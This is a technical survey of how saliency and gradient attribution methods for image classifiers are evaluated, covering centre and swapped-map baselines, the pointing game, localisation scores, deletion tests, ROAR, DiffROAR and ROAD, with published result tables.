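A linear model's map differs from the network's gradient both because it comes from a different model and because it is the same for every image. To keep the model the same, an evaluator can average the network's own attributions over many images and use that average as the map for every image. The average should use absolute values, because the ranking does and because positive and negative slopes would otherwise cancel. It should exclude the images being scored. If the individual gradients score higher than this average, the difference must come from tailoring the map to the image, since both come from the same network. Averaging separately within each predicted class gives a stricter test, because it also holds the class fixed.

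*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses a related calculation, though not as a baseline. For each ImageNet validation image, it finds a small set of GoogLeNet's internal channels that is enough to preserve the class score. It then averages these selections over all images of a class and takes the highest-scoring channel as the most important for that class. In the visualised examples, these channels looked highly specific to their classes. Averaging suits channels because a channel detects the same kind of pattern in every image. A given pixel may show a beak in one photograph and sky in another, so an average over pixels can retain only patterns that tend to appear in the same place.

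A centre map scores each pixel by its closeness to the middle of the image and needs neither a network nor labels. Where objects tend to appear elsewhere, as cars do in the lower half of street scenes, a map of average object positions in the training images would be a stronger baseline.

The third option is to score the network's attribution for one image on a different image. The swapped map comes from the right network and has the same speckle and spread of values as the map it replaces. Averaging many speckled maps produces a much smoother one, and Song and colleagues showed that smoothness alone can change a retraining score. Swapping avoids this problem. The evaluator can shuffle the maps among all the images many times and check how often a shuffled set scores as well as the correctly matched one. Swapping only between images with the same predicted class keeps the class information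 and tests whether a map fits its own image better than it fits others in that class.

Average and swapped maps can differ greatly in strength as baselines. Suppose an object is in the upper half of 80% of images and the lower half of the rest, and an attribution always highlights the half that contains it. The average of these maps favours the upper half, so it is correct for 80% of images. A map swapped in from a random image is correct only when both images have the object in the same half, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The average never does worse than the swap in this setting because it always favours the more common position. If the object were equally likely to be in either half, both would be correct for 50% of images.

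### The centre map in the pointing game

The pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the named object, has the best-documented centre baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and 40,137 from COCO, two collections of photographs with labelled objects. They gave each method a category to locate, counted a hit if the point fell within 15 pixels of the object, and averaged the hit rates over categories. They also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the objects of the named category covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category was present.

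Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi repeated the comparison with new implementations and added the network ResNet50. The figures below are hit rates in per cent.

| Study | Map | VOC, all | VOC, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Centre point | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| | Gradient, VGG16 | 76.0 | 56.8 | 37.1 | 30.7 |
| | Gradient, GoogLeNet | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
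| | Layer-wise relevance propagation, CNN-S | 68.1 | 41.3 | 32.5 | 24.0 |
| Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi | Centre point | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
| | Gradient, VGG16 | 76.3 | 56.9 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| | Gradient, ResNet50 | 72.3 | 56.8 | 35.0 | 29.4 |
| | Deconvolution, ResNet50 | 68.6 | 44.7 | 30.0 | 21.9 |
| | Grad-CAM, ResNet50 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 |

Always pointing at the centre of the photograph scores 69.6% on the full VOC set. Without that baseline, the gradient's 72.3% on ResNet50 would look respectable. Two established methods, layer-wise relevance propagation and deconvolution, scored slightly below the baseline.

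The gradient always scored higher than the centre point, and its lead was larger on the difficult images. On ResNet50 the lead grew from 2.7 points on all VOC images to 14.4 on the difficult ones. Large objects usually cover the middle of the picture, so both maps hit them easily and the difference between the maps shrinks. The centre point's hit rate is far lower on COCO than on VOC, probably because the objects are smaller and because Zhang and colleagues used exact outlines on COCO but bounding boxes on VOC.

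These results show that the gradient contains information about where the object is in a particular image. They are weaker evidence that this information comes from the network, because neither study included an edge filter, which also responds to the particular image. The difficult subset adds a little evidence that it does, because its images contain a second category and an edge filter would produce the same map for both. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the gradient maps slightly, which improved the maps' hit rates, since the highest point of a speckled map may be a single stray pixel.

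Implementation details can change a method's score by as much as its lead over the centre baseline. In the original study, which used an improved version of deconvolution, the method scored 75.5% with VGG16 on the full VOC set, six points above the centre baseline. In the later study it scored 67.5%, two points below the baseline.

### The centre map in object localisation

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe et al., 2020) compares a centre map with six weakly supervised methods, which learn to find objects from image labels alone. All six build on class activation mapping (CAM), which computes a coarse map from the last layers of a classifier, so the comparison does not test input gradients directly.

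For the ImageNet and CUB bird photographs, the evaluators keep the pixels above a threshold and draw a box round them. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The score, MaxBoxAcc, is the percentage of correct boxes at the best threshold. For OpenImages photographs, the score is average precision over pixels. The centre map is a round Gaussian bump. Every threshold leaves a centred disc, so trying all thresholds amounts to finding the best centred square for the whole dataset, and the bump's width makes no difference.

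| Map | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of the six methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Model trained on a few labelled objects per class | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

The scores in the table are averages over three network architectures. CAM scored 9 to 13 points higher than the centre map, and five later methods scored at most 2 points higher than CAM. After tuning, two of those five still scored below the centre map on CUB with the InceptionV3 network (57.7 and 59.6, compared with 59.7). When Choe and colleagues chose the settings at random, 66% of the results on CUB were worse than the centre map.

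A map that scores low here is not necessarily a bad explanation. Choe and colleagues suspect that CUB is hard for these methods because every image contains a bird, so the classifier uses only the parts that distinguish one species from another. A map that marks just the head might describe such a classifier correctly and still produce a box too small to count. The centre map has an advantage because its box is about the size of a whole bird.

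The same effect may explain an odd result from Zhang and colleagues. Their contrastive method, which subtracts the evidence against a class from the evidence for it, was the best at pointing. But when they used it to draw boxes round the main object in ImageNet photographs, its error rate was 57.0%, against 41.6% for the gradient and 48.1% for CAM. They did not include a centre map in this test. The centred square's 52.5% accuracy in the later study corresponds to an error rate of 47.5%, lower than that of either the contrastive method or CAM. This is only a rough comparison, since CAM did much better under the later protocol.

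Localisation systems have since scored well above the centre map on CUB. *Constrained Sampling for Class-Agnostic Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) reports 89.7 for F-CAM and 97.0 for its own method. Progress on ImageNet has been slower. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024), TS-CAM, a method for transformer networks, reached 90.2 on CUB but 66.8 on ImageNet, about 14 points above the centre map's earlier score there. These are gains in outlining whole objects, and we can infer little from them about explanation.

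The 2024 study also indicates that CAM's lead depends heavily on tuning. With ResNet50, CAM scored 70.4 on CUB and 64.1 on ImageNet when the experimenters used true boxes to select the trained model. When they selected it by classification accuracy instead, CAM scored about 29 to 33 on CUB and 46 to 47 on ImageNet, well below the 59.7 and 52.5 that Choe and colleagues measured for the centre map. Selecting the model with boxes generated with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, avoided most of the loss. An evaluator who uses labelled objects to tune an attribution method, for instance to choose how much to blur a gradient, should tune the fixed map on the same objects.

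### Features that stay in place and features that move

How well a fixed map can do depends on the dataset. If the informative part of the image is equally likely to be in any of m separate places, a fixed map that selects one of them is correct for 1/m of the images, which is 50% for two places and 5% for twenty. If one place is more common than the others, the best fixed map selects that place and is correct as often as it occurs.

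At the other extreme, the informative features are always in the same place. In a table of patient measurements, the third column is blood pressure for every patient. Brain scans aligned to a common template are similar, as are centred and scaled photographs of clothes. A fixed map can then be a correct explanation. If a network relies on the same three columns for every patient, an accurate attribution will list those columns every time and score the same as the average attribution over all patients. This tie isn't a failure of the gradient, but the dataset can't show whether the gradient would follow a feature that moved.

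A fixed map can be wrong even when every feature keeps the same position, because a model may rely on different positions for different inputs. Suppose a risk score is the larger of two measurements, max(x₁, x₂). Its gradient is (1, 0) when the first is larger and (0, 1) when the second is. A fixed map must rank the same measurement first for every input, so it is wrong whenever the other one sets the score. A gradient attribution that did no better than a fixed map on this model would have missed some of this variation between inputs.

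When the informative features move from image to image, a fixed map cannot adjust to their positions, so a good attribution should clearly beat it. If the two tie, the result needs an explanation. To look for one, Shah and colleagues built two versions of their BlockMNIST images, one in which the digit's position varies and one in which it is fixed.

Most photograph collections lie between these extremes, so a single average mixes images where a fixed map is nearly right with images where it is badly wrong. It helps to group the images by the object's distance from the centre and report results for the gradient and the fixed map in each group. The pointing game's difficult subset does this only indirectly, since it selects for small objects rather than off-centre ones, and the centre point still hits 42.6% of the time on VOC. An evaluator could go further and keep only the images where the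 centre point misses. The centre baseline would then score zero by construction, so a swapped map would be a more useful comparison.

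## Scoring gradients and baselines by removing pixels and retraining

The pointing game and the box tests require photographs with marked objects, and they reward a map for finding the object even if the network ignored it. Removal tests need only the class labels. The evaluator hides the pixels that a ranking puts first, or those it puts last, and measures how well a network can classify what is left. This works for any ranking, so the evaluator can score a gradient, a random ranking, an edge filter and the weights of a linear model on the same scale.

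### Deletion and insertion on the original network

In a deletion test, the evaluator leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces an image's pixels a few at a time with a fill-in value, such as grey, starting with the top-ranked ones. If the ranking is right, the network's score for the class should fall quickly, so a small area under the score curve is good. An insertion test starts from an image filled entirely with that value and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a fast rise in the score is good.

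Gradients can look excellent in such tests. Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, replaced half the pixels of handwritten digits with the dataset's average value. Their network was 99.0% accurate on intact digits. It scored 73.0% after they removed a random half, 25.2% after they removed the half with the largest gradients, and 97.9% after they removed the half with the smallest. (They used gradients of the training loss, not of a logit.)

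The weakness of these tests is that the network never saw images with holes during training. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet photographs with a random 90% of their pixels removed. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, a drop of about 76 points, while the retrained network lost only about 13. By that comparison, the other 63 or so points come from the original network's unfamiliarity with damaged images.

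They also built a small dataset to show that a deletion test can reward a bad ranking. Each example has 16 features,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the label says whether z is positive. The vector a is non-zero only in its first four entries, so only four features carry the signal z. The noise η enters through d, which affects all the features, and ε is separate noise for each feature. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. The accuracy of the original linear model dropped quickly, as if the ranking were good. When they refitted the model after each removal, accuracy held up until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

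The deletion test did measure which features the original model depended on, while the refitted test measured which features were informative about the label. Because the noise η is shared, the original model can use the uninformative features to cancel it, which makes them suppressor variables. Deleting them therefore makes its predictions worse. The refitted model can instead cancel the noise using the features that remain.

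Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested removal scores in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand, so that they knew which pixels mattered. The network counts the pixels of several known colours and predicts the most common one, so every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally. They ranked attribution methods by how well the maps matched these pixels, then ranked them again by each of three removal scores. The third score, Sensitivity-N, measures how closely the summed attributions of a group of pixels track the change in output when that group is removed. The table gives the correlation between each removal score's ranking and the ranking based on the known pixels, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

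| Removal score | Network that ignores unfamiliar colours | Network that reacts unpredictably to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable network, which imitates how trained networks behave on strange inputs, the insertion ranking was unrelated to the true one. Agreement was only moderate even with the well-behaved network, perhaps because the comparison with the known pixels depends on the size of each attribution value, while insertion and deletion use only the order. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, so the exact correlations may differ for trained networks. The experiment also can't test retraining, because retraining would replace the hand-set weights.

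### How the fill-in value changes the winner

For a linear logit with weight wᵢ on pixel i, replacing the value xᵢ with a fill-in value cᵢ lowers the logit by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ). If the fill-in is zero, the drop is wᵢxᵢ. Deleting a pixel with weight 3 and value 0.1 then lowers the logit by 0.3, while deleting a second pixel with weight 1 and value 0.9 lowers it by 0.9. Gradient × input ranks the second pixel first and gets the better deletion score, although the plain gradient is correct that the logit is more sensitive to the first. If the evaluator darkened both pixels by the same amount, the plain gradient would get the better score.

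Picard, Boissin and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. If the evaluator replaces removed pixels with zero, the optimal methods include gradient × input and integrated gradients. If the evaluator adds uniform random noise to the pixels instead, the calculation no longer depends on the pixel's own value, and the plain gradient and SmoothGrad become optimal.

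They found the same instability in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, and the deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill-in. The insertion ranking was much more stable across eleven fill-ins, but this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, which favored methods that made the image look normal again in the fewest steps. For deletion, 80% of the score came while the images still resembled normal ones.

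Picard and colleagues want a fill-in that removes information without making the image strange, and none of the common ones did both well. The network even confidently predicted a class for many images that contained only fill-in. They instead generate an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer and take the fill-in from it. This balanced the two goals better, but evaluators have to generate a new fill-in for every model they test.

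The fill value can have a large effect even on simple images. Subramanian and colleagues trained networks to tell zeros from ones and kept only two of each image's 784 pixels. Accuracy was 99.5% when they filled the rest with the dataset's mean and 78.7% when they used the image's darkest value. With the brightest value, the effects of removing top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels swapped.

### Remove and retrain, step by step

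Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR so that the network being tested has seen damaged images before. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Use it to compute an attribution for every training and test image.
3. In each image, replace the top-ranked t% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
4. Train a new network of the same architecture on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
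5. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

They repeated the last three steps for t = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, training five networks for each value because accuracy varies between runs. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking, since it means the ranking found pixels that the new network needed. The mean colour works as a blank because the new network has learned that it carries no information. To score a baseline, the evaluator replaces the attribution in step 2 with the random ranking or edge filter and changes nothing else.

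Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse, keep-and-retrain, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and blanks out the rest, so higher accuracy is better. This test separated the methods much less clearly, and they concluded that finding pixels worth keeping is easier than finding those whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

### Predictive power and DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues express both tests in terms of predictive power. Let S be a rule that selects some coordinates of each image, and let x_S be the image with all other coordinates set to zero. For an architecture M,

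PredPower(S) = the highest value of P[f(x_S) = y] over all classifiers f in M,

where y is the correct label. Nobody can search all the classifiers an architecture allows, so Shah and colleagues estimate the maximum by training a new network on the selected coordinates. Training may miss the best classifier, in which case the estimate will tend to be too low.

DiffROAR compares the two ends of a ranking:

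DiffROAR(k) = PredPower(top k%) − PredPower(bottom k%).

They compute it in four steps:

1. Train a network and rank every image's coordinates by the size of the input gradient.
2. For a level k, select the top k% and the bottom k% of coordinates in each image.
3. Make two altered copies of the training and test sets, one with only the top coordinates and one with only the bottom ones.
4. Train a new network on each copy, measure its accuracy on the matching test set, and subtract.

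A coordinate here is one colour value, so the procedure may keep a pixel's red value and remove its blue value. A random baseline should also select colour values individually. If it selected whole pixels, the two rankings would leave different kinds of gaps in the image.

Shah and colleagues used eleven levels (5%, 10%, 20%, up to 100%) and averaged five runs. That makes 11 levels × 2 ends × 5 runs = 110 trainings per attribution, not counting the original network. Comparing a gradient, a random ranking and a linear map takes 330. An evaluator can avoid ten trainings per attribution by skipping the 100% level, where every ranking keeps the whole image.

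The computation needed for retraining limits which datasets researchers use. Shah and colleagues replaced the full 1,000-class ImageNet task with a version that has ten classes and 80,000 images. The ROAR experiments in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used the small images of CIFAR-10 and left out ImageNet because of the number of retrainings. They covered eight methods at five levels with three runs, or 120 trainings. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, which comes to 2,700 trainings.

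### How to read the curve

A positive DiffROAR means that the coordinates with the largest gradients are more informative than those with the smallest. A negative value means the opposite and counts against assumption (A).

A random ranking has an expected score of zero because reversing it gives an equally likely ranking. The top k% and bottom k% of pixels therefore have the same expected predictive power for every architecture and level.

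Measured values still scatter around zero, and a difference is meaningful only if it is larger than that scatter. We can estimate the scatter from the accuracies Hooker and colleagues published for random rankings. Keeping a random 10% of pixels and removing a random 90% should give equal accuracy, and on ImageNet the averages over five runs were 63.60% and 63.53%. Across their five levels, the difference never exceeded 0.08 points on ImageNet, but it reached 0.88 points on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with only 2,443 test images. So a gradient that scores half a point above zero on Birdsnap has not clearly beaten a random ranking.

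When the top and bottom selections each contain k% of an image's coordinates, they overlap once k exceeds 50, and they then share (2k − 100)% of the coordinates. At k = 80, they share 60%, which is three quarters of each selection. At k = 100, both contain every coordinate, so DiffROAR is zero for any ranking. The curve therefore often shrinks towards zero on the right, which is little evidence about the ranking.

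The ten-coordinate dataset from the previous section shows how much the level matters. One of the first five coordinates holds the label, and a classifier that does not receive that coordinate is right half the time. The other nine coordinates are zero. The table gives DiffROAR, calculated from these rules, in percentage points.

| Share of coordinates kept | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
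| Ranking that always puts the label's coordinate first | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Fixed map from a linear model | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Random ranking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 10%, the fixed map keeps one coordinate, which holds the label in a fifth of the examples, so accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. Keeping only the bottom coordinate gives 50%, because it never holds the label. At 50%, the fixed map keeps all five useful coordinates and ties with the perfect ranking, although it never identifies which one holds the label. An evaluator who tested only that level would conclude that tailoring the ranking to the input does not improve accuracy.

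### Why the top pixels alone cannot test assumption (A)

Assumption (A) compares coordinates with large gradients to coordinates with small ones. The accuracy from the large-gradient coordinates doesn't measure the accuracy from the small-gradient ones, and both can be high when an image contains redundant information.

Adding a random ranking does not fully solve this. Suppose networks reach 70% accuracy when trained on the top 20% of coordinates, 65% on a random 20%, and 75% on the bottom 20%. The gradient ranking beats the random one, but the coordinates with the smallest gradients are the most informative, so (A) is false. This could happen if the middle of the ranking is uninformative, because a random selection includes coordinates from the middle, which could lower its accuracy below that of both the top and the bottom.

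The opposite mistake is also possible. If a ranking selects pixels in clumps, random pixels may beat both its top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels simply because the random ones are scattered. DiffROAR can still be positive, because much of the effect of clumping cancels if both sets are similarly clumped.

Shah and colleagues say that ROAR essentially measures the predictive power of the top coordinates. Strictly, removing the top 30% of pixels and retraining measures the predictive power of the bottom 70%, while keep-and-retrain measures that of the top pixels. Apart from differences in fill-in and how colour is treated, DiffROAR at level k is keep-and-retrain accuracy at k% minus ROAR accuracy after removing (100 − k)%. Anyone who has run both tests at matching levels can calculate it without training more networks.

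DiffROAR doesn't check the whole order either. At k = 10%, the order of the middle 80% of coordinates doesn't affect the score, and the score can be positive at every level even when many pairs of coordinates are in the wrong order.

### Class information in the shape of the mask

A retrained network can learn from the positions of the removed pixels as well as from the pixels that remain. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, by Rong and colleagues, gives the example of a task in which the label says whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution marks the object's side. Blanking out that side removes the object, but a retrained network can still read the label from the position of the blank. Accuracy then doesn't fall, so the good attribution gets a bad ROAR score.

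DiffROAR fails on the same example. At k = 50%, the top selection shows the object and the bottom selection shows a blank where the object was. A model retrained on either can reach 100% accuracy, so a perfect attribution scores zero, the same as a random ranking. The top and bottom masks at 50% are always opposites, so they carry the same information about the class. At other levels they may carry different amounts, and the leak could raise or lower the DiffROAR score.

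Rong and colleagues separate the leak from the rest with an identity from information theory. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the filled-in image, and let I stand for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the pixel values, which the evaluator wants to measure. The second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the filled-in image. If that image plainly shows which pixels were removed, the mask adds nothing, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

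To see how large the leak can be, they trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. On CIFAR-10, masks from a smoothed version of integrated gradients gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the full images. The masks come from a network that has already classified the images, so a new network's accuracy may partly come from recovering the old network's prediction, as it can with per-class maps. Rankings calculated from the true label are even riskier. In the digit experiments of Subramanian and colleagues, removing the 10% of pixels ranked lowest by the signed loss gradient raised accuracy from 99.0% to 99.6%, probably because the choice of pixels depended partly on the correct label.

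The remedy is the noisy averaging described earlier, which makes the missing pixels hard to detect. The four neighbours that share a side with a missing pixel each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each get 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, Rong and colleagues solve the equations for all the missing pixels together. They add noise so that a network can't recognise the averages.

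They tested this on eight attribution methods by comparing two orders of removal, most important pixels first and least important first. A good method should do well in both. With a fixed fill-in, the rankings of the methods under the two orders had a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill-in, the correlation rose to 0.61. The new fill-in also made retraining less important. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels went first and 0.94 when the least important went first, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with the fixed fill-in.

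Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the new procedure ROAD, short for "remove and debias". Scoring one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903. Researchers still use ROAD to check for leakage. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores for three ImageNet classifiers alongside ordinary insertion and deletion scores.

ROAD replaces each removed pixel with an average of its neighbours, which restores part of the information the evaluator meant to remove. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of about 0.89, so removing pixels according to a speckled ranking, such as the plain gradient's, may remove very little information. The random baseline therefore still needs to have the same spatial grain as the attribution.

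*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) instead avoids leaving holes in the image. It uses images that contain a planted trigger, a pattern that the network has learned to associate with a particular class, and replaces the top-ranked pixels with those of the clean image. The altered regions therefore look natural and reveal little about the mask. However, this only tests whether an attribution can find the trigger, which may be much easier than finding the features of a bird.

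### When the new network learns something else

Retraining avoids testing a network on unfamiliar images, but the retrained network is not the one the explanation describes. Suppose two pixels each carry a perfect copy of the label, and the original network uses only the first. Its gradient is correctly (1, 0). A new network trained on either pixel alone reaches 100% accuracy, so DiffROAR is zero. A deletion test on the original network would show that only the first pixel matters.

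Shah and colleagues defend retraining by citing evidence that networks with the same architecture learn similar features in different runs. That evidence is reassuring for networks trained on the same images, but retraining uses altered images, which may lack the features that the original network preferred. Even with unaltered images, high accuracy does not show which features a network uses. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

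Hooker and colleagues argue that a drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than no drop. If accuracy falls when the evaluator removes some pixels and retrains, those pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may carry the same information. They are right that unchanged accuracy is ambiguous, but their inference from a drop is less secure, since the original network could have ignored informative pixels that a new one would have learned to use.

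They also exclude models that select a few features and ignore the rest. For these models, the evaluator should either mask the ignored features before retraining or recalculate the attribution after each round of removal.

An evaluator can run ROAD or a deletion test on the original network alongside the retraining test. If the gradient beats a random ranking in both, neither unfamiliar images nor a change in the features the network uses is likely to fully explain the result. If the tests disagree, the evaluator needs a dataset whose informative features are known, such as BlockMNIST.

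### Redundant features

Shah and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every feature is positive in one class and negative in the other. Any single feature is then enough to predict the label, so every ranking has a DiffROAR of zero at every level. A tie between the gradient and a random ranking on such data results from the data, so it can't be used to judge the gradient.

Partial redundancy is easier to handle. If four features carry the same information, ROAR accuracy stays steady until the last one is removed, then drops sharply. Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy at several levels of removal to detect the drop.

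Before drawing conclusions from a tie, an evaluator can check the random ranking's accuracy at the smallest level. If keeping a random 5% of coordinates gives nearly full accuracy, keeping the top 5% of any ranking can't do much better, and DiffROAR can be clearly positive only if keeping the bottom 5% does much worse than keeping a random 5%. It also helps to score a ranking that should succeed, such as one that puts the pixels of a marked object first. If that ranking also ties with random, the test is too insensitive for the dataset.

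### What Shah and colleagues checked

Shah and colleagues argue that the fill-in value should not matter in DiffROAR, because they treat every image the same way and the new network learns to ignore that value. To test this, they replaced the zeros with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, and the results did not change. This is good evidence that their findings do not depend on the value zero, but weaker evidence against mask leakage, since patches of random noise in a smooth photograph may be as easy to spot as black ones. The averaging method of Rong and colleagues would have been a stricter check.

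On CIFAR-10, the gap between standard and robust models remained when Shah and colleagues lowered the learning rate for retraining from 0.1 to 0.01. It also remained when they retrained without momentum and without weight decay.

Skipping retraining made the results inconsistent across architectures. With the original networks, the gradients of standard ResNets violated assumption (A) and those of robust ResNets satisfied it, as they had with retraining, but the gradients of both standard and robust multi-layer perceptrons satisfied it. Shah and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to unfamiliar images, which affect some architectures more than others, especially when few coordinates remain. They therefore rely on the retrained results.

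Unfamiliar images are a plausible cause, but may not be the only one. A perceptron's gradient could correctly identify the pixels that the perceptron uses, even if other pixels are just as informative to a newly trained network. The gradient would then pass a test on the original network but tie with a random ranking after retraining, and both results would be correct.

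## Reading the results of the comparison for input gradients

Plain gradients have done worse than a random ranking in some tests and clearly better in others. The results are easier to reconcile once we know how each experiment used the gradient to rank the pixels and how it then altered them.

### ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap

Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food-101. They tested three basic methods: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and guided backprop, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. They also tested ways of combining the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad averages the gradients, SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

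The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent, after removing the top-ranked 50% or 90% of pixels. Lower is better.

| Ranking | ImageNet, 50% | ImageNet, 90% | Food-101, 50% | Food-101, 90% | Birdsnap, 50% | Birdsnap, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69.13 | 63.53 | 75.80 | 68.37 | 51.10 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 71.61 | 65.94 | 78.91 | 69.58 | 56.30 | 44.33 |
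| Plain gradient | 70.97 | 66.75 | 83.09 | 78.36 | 58.29 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.03 | 68.20 | 83.78 | 80.87 | 64.12 | 60.30 |
| Guided backprop | 71.18 | 70.38 | 77.25 | 75.69 | 55.47 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 41.55 | 11.09 | 64.83 | 8.34 | 32.98 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 39.23 | 10.41 | 67.40 | 15.69 | 33.24 | 9.23 |

The plain gradient did worse than the random ranking on all three datasets at all five removal levels. With 90% of pixels removed, the gap was 3 points on ImageNet, 10 on Food-101 and 18 on Birdsnap. The gradient also did worse than the edge filter in every case except ImageNet at 50%. Hooker and colleagues write that all three basic methods were worse than random at every level, but in their figures guided backprop did better than random on each dataset with 10% of pixels removed, by between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

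The edge filter itself lost to the random ranking in 14 of 15 comparisons, perhaps because its blanks trace the object's outline.

Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed value of the gradient, from the largest positive slopes to the largest negative ones. Assumption (A), however, is about the size of the slope. If (A) is true, the last pixels in a signed ranking should be among the most important, and removing the top 90% leaves only those pixels in the image. Accuracy should then stay high, so the high accuracy they observed is consistent with (A).

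The keep-and-retrain results are consistent with this interpretation. The table compares networks trained on 10% of the pixels, chosen from the top of the signed ranking, from the bottom, or at random.

| Pixels kept | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% with the most positive slopes | 67.63 | 78.82 | 57.51 |
| 10% with the most negative slopes | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Random 10% | 63.60 | 68.13 | 37.24 |

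Both ends of the ranking beat the random selection, by about 19 or 20 points on Birdsnap. Some of that lead may come from class information leaking through the mask, since a random mask cannot leak any. But the figures are not evidence that pixels with steep slopes are uninformative. The two ends differ by only 0.5 to 1.4 points, which is the DiffROAR score of the signed ranking.

Hooker and colleagues also squared the gradients before ranking, which gives the same order as ranking by absolute value, as assumption (A) describes. All three basic methods then did slightly better than random. So the often-cited finding that gradients are worse than random applies to the signed ranking.

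The two methods that average squared gradients or take the variance of gradients did far better. Classic SmoothGrad did not. With 90% of pixels removed, it left accuracy at 83.14% on Food-101 and 65.02% on Birdsnap, close to the 84.54% and 66.65% for intact images. Squaring alone helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from combining it with averaging.

Averaging also makes a map smoother, and Song and colleagues showed that smoothing alone can improve a ROAR score. Smoothing probably doesn't explain the whole result here. Networks trained on the top 10% of pixels from SmoothGrad-Squared reached 63.25% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 11.09% for the bottom 10%. If both selections are similarly clumped, clumping can't explain the 52-point gap. But a centre map might also produce a large gap, and Hooker and colleagues did not include one.

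### DiffROAR on four datasets

Shah and colleagues ranked coordinates by the absolute value of the slope, so their experiment tests assumption (A) directly. They used SVHN (digits in natural photographs), Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and the ten-class version of ImageNet. Their baselines were a random ranking and attributions from a linear model.

| Dataset | Network | Score of the standard network's gradient |
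|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Perceptron with two hidden layers | Above zero at every level below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST | Perceptron with two hidden layers | No better than either baseline at most levels |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Below zero and below both baselines when under 40% of coordinates remain |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Below zero and below both baselines when under 40% of coordinates remain |

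The gradient therefore passed on one dataset, roughly tied on another and failed on two. It did better on the two datasets with simpler images, but those were also the ones that used perceptrons, so the main experiment can't separate the effect of the images from that of the architecture.

The result depends on the architecture. Shah and colleagues repeated the test with three other convolutional networks and reported scores for the 20% level. DenseNet121 scored about −5 points, InceptionV3 about 2 and VGG11 about 1. Only the DenseNet121 score is a clear failure, and the other two look more like ties. In their abstract, Shah and colleagues claim only that the gradients of standard models "may grossly violate" the assumption.

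Differentiating the training loss instead of the predicted class's logit made less difference. Loss gradients also gave negative scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 when less than about 30% of coordinates remained.

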